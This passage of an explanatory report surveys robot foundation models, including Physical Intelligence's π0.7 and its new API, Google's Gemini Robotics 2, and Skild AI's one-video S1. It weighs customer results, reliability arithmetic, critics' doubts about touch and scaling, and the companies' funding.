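Two customers described their experience in the February post. Weave folds laundry at a San Francisco laundromat with a fine-tuned π0.6. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the model's general training, repeated missed grasps per load fell by 42%, and remote workers had to step in half as often. Ultra packs online orders in warehouses, and one of its robots worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy.

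If Ultra measures autonomy as a share of time, as Weave does, people handled about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One remote worker could then look after several robots. If ten robots needed help independently of each other, two or more would need it at once only about 5% of the time. So a warehouse can profit from a robot that is far from fully autonomous.

The customer data that helped Weave came from Weave itself. If laundry recordings made Ultra's robots pack better, that would be a stronger sign of a shared brain, but the February post contains no such comparison.

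On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened the test version of its API. Customers upload recordings, fine-tune a model on computers that the company manages, and run their robots over the internet. One early partner, Actor, has an autonomous wheel loader in Utah that scoops material into a dump truck on a commercial job, with no operator in the machine. Another, Almond, used the API for a robot that removes rough edges from spacers, which are parts of the robot itself. Almond eventually wants the robot to build its own successors. Physical Intelligence showed both machines on video but gave no success rates.

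The models can evidently adapt to machines as different as a wheel loader and a pair of light arms. But customers fine-tune a model for their own use, so the product is a shared starting point for many models rather than the single model that the company envisions as a general brain.

Some early users had connection problems when running robots over the internet. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds. A hosted model that tolerated the same delay and had the same computing time would have roughly 110 to 200 milliseconds left for the network.

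### Why does the product still need fine-tuning?

Physical Intelligence says the newest model in the API needs less fine-tuning data, but gives no figure. In the earlier arithmetic, *c* is falling but not zero. Levine's argument, by contrast, is about future robots that need only a prompt.

The company's explanation starts with the enormous range of physical work. It wrote in October that robotic construction, surgery and warehouse automation "each requires an entire company", and that these companies would face insurmountable problems if each had to solve physical intelligence from scratch. It also expects to learn from its customers where its models fail, so that the next generation can do more. On this account, customers who fine-tune today's models are helping to build one that will need less fine-tuning.

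Reliability is another, plainer reason. At 150 orders an hour, a packing robot that succeeds 99% of the time fails about 12 times in an eight-hour shift, and one that succeeds 80% of the time fails 240 times. On unfamiliar tasks, 80% is at the top of π0.7's usual range. A business that repeats one job thousands of times can easily justify a few days of demonstrations to get from 80% to 99%, but nobody would do that in a home, where the job changes every few minutes.

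The continued use of fine-tuning in warehouses is therefore only weak evidence against recombination. A more informative measure would be how many hours of demonstrations a new customer needs to reach, say, 95%, and how that number changes from one model to the next. If Levine is right, the hours needed should fall fastest for jobs that combine familiar skills.

Fine-tuning may even work against the goal of a general robot brain. In the experiment with coloured cubes and plates, π0.5 was much worse at new combinations after full fine-tuning on four tasks than after a lighter method. A customer who fine-tunes a general model on one narrow job may get a reliable machine that has lost some of its flexibility.

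### Google's planner and its robot bodies

Google DeepMind has the same goal but relies more on a separate reasoning model. Parada (2026) announced the company's Gemini Robotics 2 family on 30 July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. The family includes a VLA that moves the robot and a planner that talks to people, chooses the steps and checks whether each one is finished. The planner can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

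This division addresses π0.7's main weakness, choosing the steps of an unfamiliar task. A planner with broad knowledge might not need coaching transcripts, because any good language model can list the steps for making toast. But the planner still has to detect when the toaster door is only half open, and the announcement includes no success rates to show how often Google's planner does this.

Google has gone further with different kinds of robot body. Its VLA can control a whole humanoid, Apptronik's Apollo 2, which walked to a table, picked up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. A smaller Google model, which runs on the robot itself, can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. π0.7 needed no examples to fold shirts with the UR5e arms, but it had already trained on other tasks with them, so the result does not show that it could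 control a completely new robot.

As of the July announcement, anybody could try the planner, but Google offered the models that move robots only to selected partners.

### Learning a task from one video

Skild AI uses a video instead of a written instruction. Its model S1, released in August 2026, is given one recording of a task and then attempts it with no further training. In training, each task comes only with a demonstration, which may show another room or body, so the model has to learn what the demonstrator is trying to achieve. *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (Wessling, 2026) reports that the company has raised nearly $1.7 billion since 2023.

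Skild AI's *Introducing S1* (2026) describes an evening when employees spent about six minutes recording one of them potting a plant. Five minutes later, the robot began potting one itself. S1 has also cooked pancakes, made pour-over coffee and assembled a kit, none of which it had trained on. Some of these tasks take ten minutes.

Skild AI also compared S1's method with ordinary written instructions, using two models with the same design and up to 100,000 hours of the same data. People corrected failures during the tests so the robot could attempt every step, and the score was the average success rate per step. The last column below shows how often the robot would complete a ten-step task at each rate if nobody helped and failures were independent.

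| Method on unfamiliar tasks | Success per step | Ten steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 9% | Almost 0% |
| One video | 66% | 1.6% |
| Fine-tuning on 2,000 demonstrations | 86% | 22% |

The real chance of finishing may be higher, because S1 often retries a failed step. But a 66% success rate per step is well short of what a robot would need to pot a plant reliably. The method still saves a lot of effort. Skild AI estimates that one video is worth about 380 demonstrations for fine-tuning, which would take about 32 hours of teleoperation if each lasted five minutes.

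The result for written instructions looks bad for π0.7's approach, since success on unfamiliar tasks rose only slowly with more data, reaching 9% at 100,000 hours. But π0.7 can also take detailed commands for each step and images of the intended result, so it might do much better than a model given only an ordinary instruction. Skild AI, which sells the alternative, ran the comparison itself.

A video also shows which skills to combine and in what order, much as a coach does, whereas Levine wants the model to work this out itself. With a video, S1 mainly has to translate the sequence into its own movements, though these include some it never practised, such as flipping a pancake.

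Skild AI questions the value of general training that only prepares a model for fine-tuning. It cites research in which models trained from scratch matched fine-tuned foundation models, given enough data for the task. It sees general training as worthwhile mainly because it lets a robot learn a task from one or a few examples. If Skild is right, the advantage of Physical Intelligence's present product would shrink as a customer collects more data, but the argument supports the company's longer-term vision of robots that need only a prompt.

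### Predicting video and action together

Other researchers build robot models on networks that generate video. Let *v* be the video of the next few seconds, *a* the robot's movements, *o* what its cameras see now and *l* the instruction. A model that predicts both can use the identity

*p*(*v*, *a* | *o*, *l*) = *p*(*v* | *o*, *l*) × *p*(*a* | *v*, *o*, *l*)

The model first predicts how the scene should change, then which movements would produce that change. It can learn the first step from ordinary video, and only the second needs recordings of robot movements. Ai and colleagues write that such training can give robot models better internal representations and movements that generalize better.

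π0.7 and its world model divide the same work between two networks, with still images in place of video. This lets the company replace the image generator when a better one appears. A joint model can learn how movement and scene affect each other along the way, for example how a cloth slides while the gripper pulls it, which a single image of the result leaves out.

AgiBot's model also predicts the scene before it predicts the movements, but it does poorly on skills with few recordings, which suggests that models that predict video still need varied robot data.

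### Reliability

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarized an October 2026 article in MIT Technology Review that collected several researchers' doubts. According to the article, the most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but are highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data. This claim matches the outside tests of π0.5, but it is too strong for π0.7 if the company's own figures are right.

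Jonathan Hurst of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics told the magazine that the idea that more training data will solve the problem is fundamentally flawed. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that the methods behind language models do not work for robotics. Most of the scaling studies found that more data helped but with diminishing returns, which puts them somewhere between these views and Levine's.

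Videos cannot settle this question because they may show the one success in 100 attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid difficulties, as Newman (2026) points out in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*. This objection applies less to the π0.7 paper, which reports scores over repeated attempts, than to the wheel loader in Utah. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* (2026) listed chopping vegetables and untangling cables among simple tasks that robots still struggle with. π0.7 can slice a zucchini about as well as a specialist, but it had trained on that task.

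### Touch and dexterity

The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that humanoids will learn dexterity from recordings of people, because video doesn't record what the hands feel. This criticism affects Physical Intelligence, whose robots work mainly from camera images and have simple two-fingered grippers. In his essay, Brooks also criticizes the belief that one humanoid body could replace many kinds of special-purpose robot. That hardly affects Physical Intelligence, which wants one model to run many different bodies.

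Agility Robotics also considers making fingers that are compliant, strong and sensitive enough to force an unsolved problem. Google is addressing it with a five-fingered hand that has 22 directions of movement and can tie knots and seal a plastic bag. Parada acknowledges that the hand must still become faster and more precise to match a person's.

One reply to the sceptics comes from Benjie Holson, a roboticist who expected them to be right. He proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of household challenges, such as frying an egg, and chose tasks that he thought would require more than cameras and simple grippers. Robots did almost all of them within three months. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" such robots, and that he learned on a visit to Physical Intelligence that its machines have no force sensing.

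Cameras can evidently replace touch more often than experts thought. A wrist camera can show a sponge bending or a cloth stretching, which is indirect evidence of force. It helps little when the gripper hides the object or when nothing visibly changes, as when a screw starts to jam. Physical Intelligence completed its own version of Holson's challenges by fine-tuning a model. The result shows that a robot without touch can learn these tasks, but it doesn't show whether the robot could do equally delicate ones from a prompt alone.

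### Money and dates

Investors have funded Physical Intelligence's vision well ahead of its product. The company raised $600 million in November 2025 in a round led by CapitalG, an Alphabet fund, and was valued at $5.6 billion that year, according to Sacra's profile. The larger round it was reportedly discussing when it released π0.7 appears to have closed, because the company has since raised money at a valuation of $11.5 billion. By late October 2026, it was in talks to raise at least another $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion.

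*Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that Physical Intelligence had no revenue yet. Skild AI, which investors valued at $14 billion in January, said in September that its annual revenue rate had passed $100 million. The gap reflects how recently Physical Intelligence opened its service, and is weak evidence of whose model is better. But it means that few paying customers have tested the idea of a shared layer so far.

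Levine has declined to give a date for a general robot brain, but in his 2025 interview with Patel he gave 2030 as his median estimate for a robot that can run a household on its own. Hurst expects it to be ten years before robots do useful work in homes. 1X's $20,000 home robot, Neo, still needs a remote operator for most tasks.
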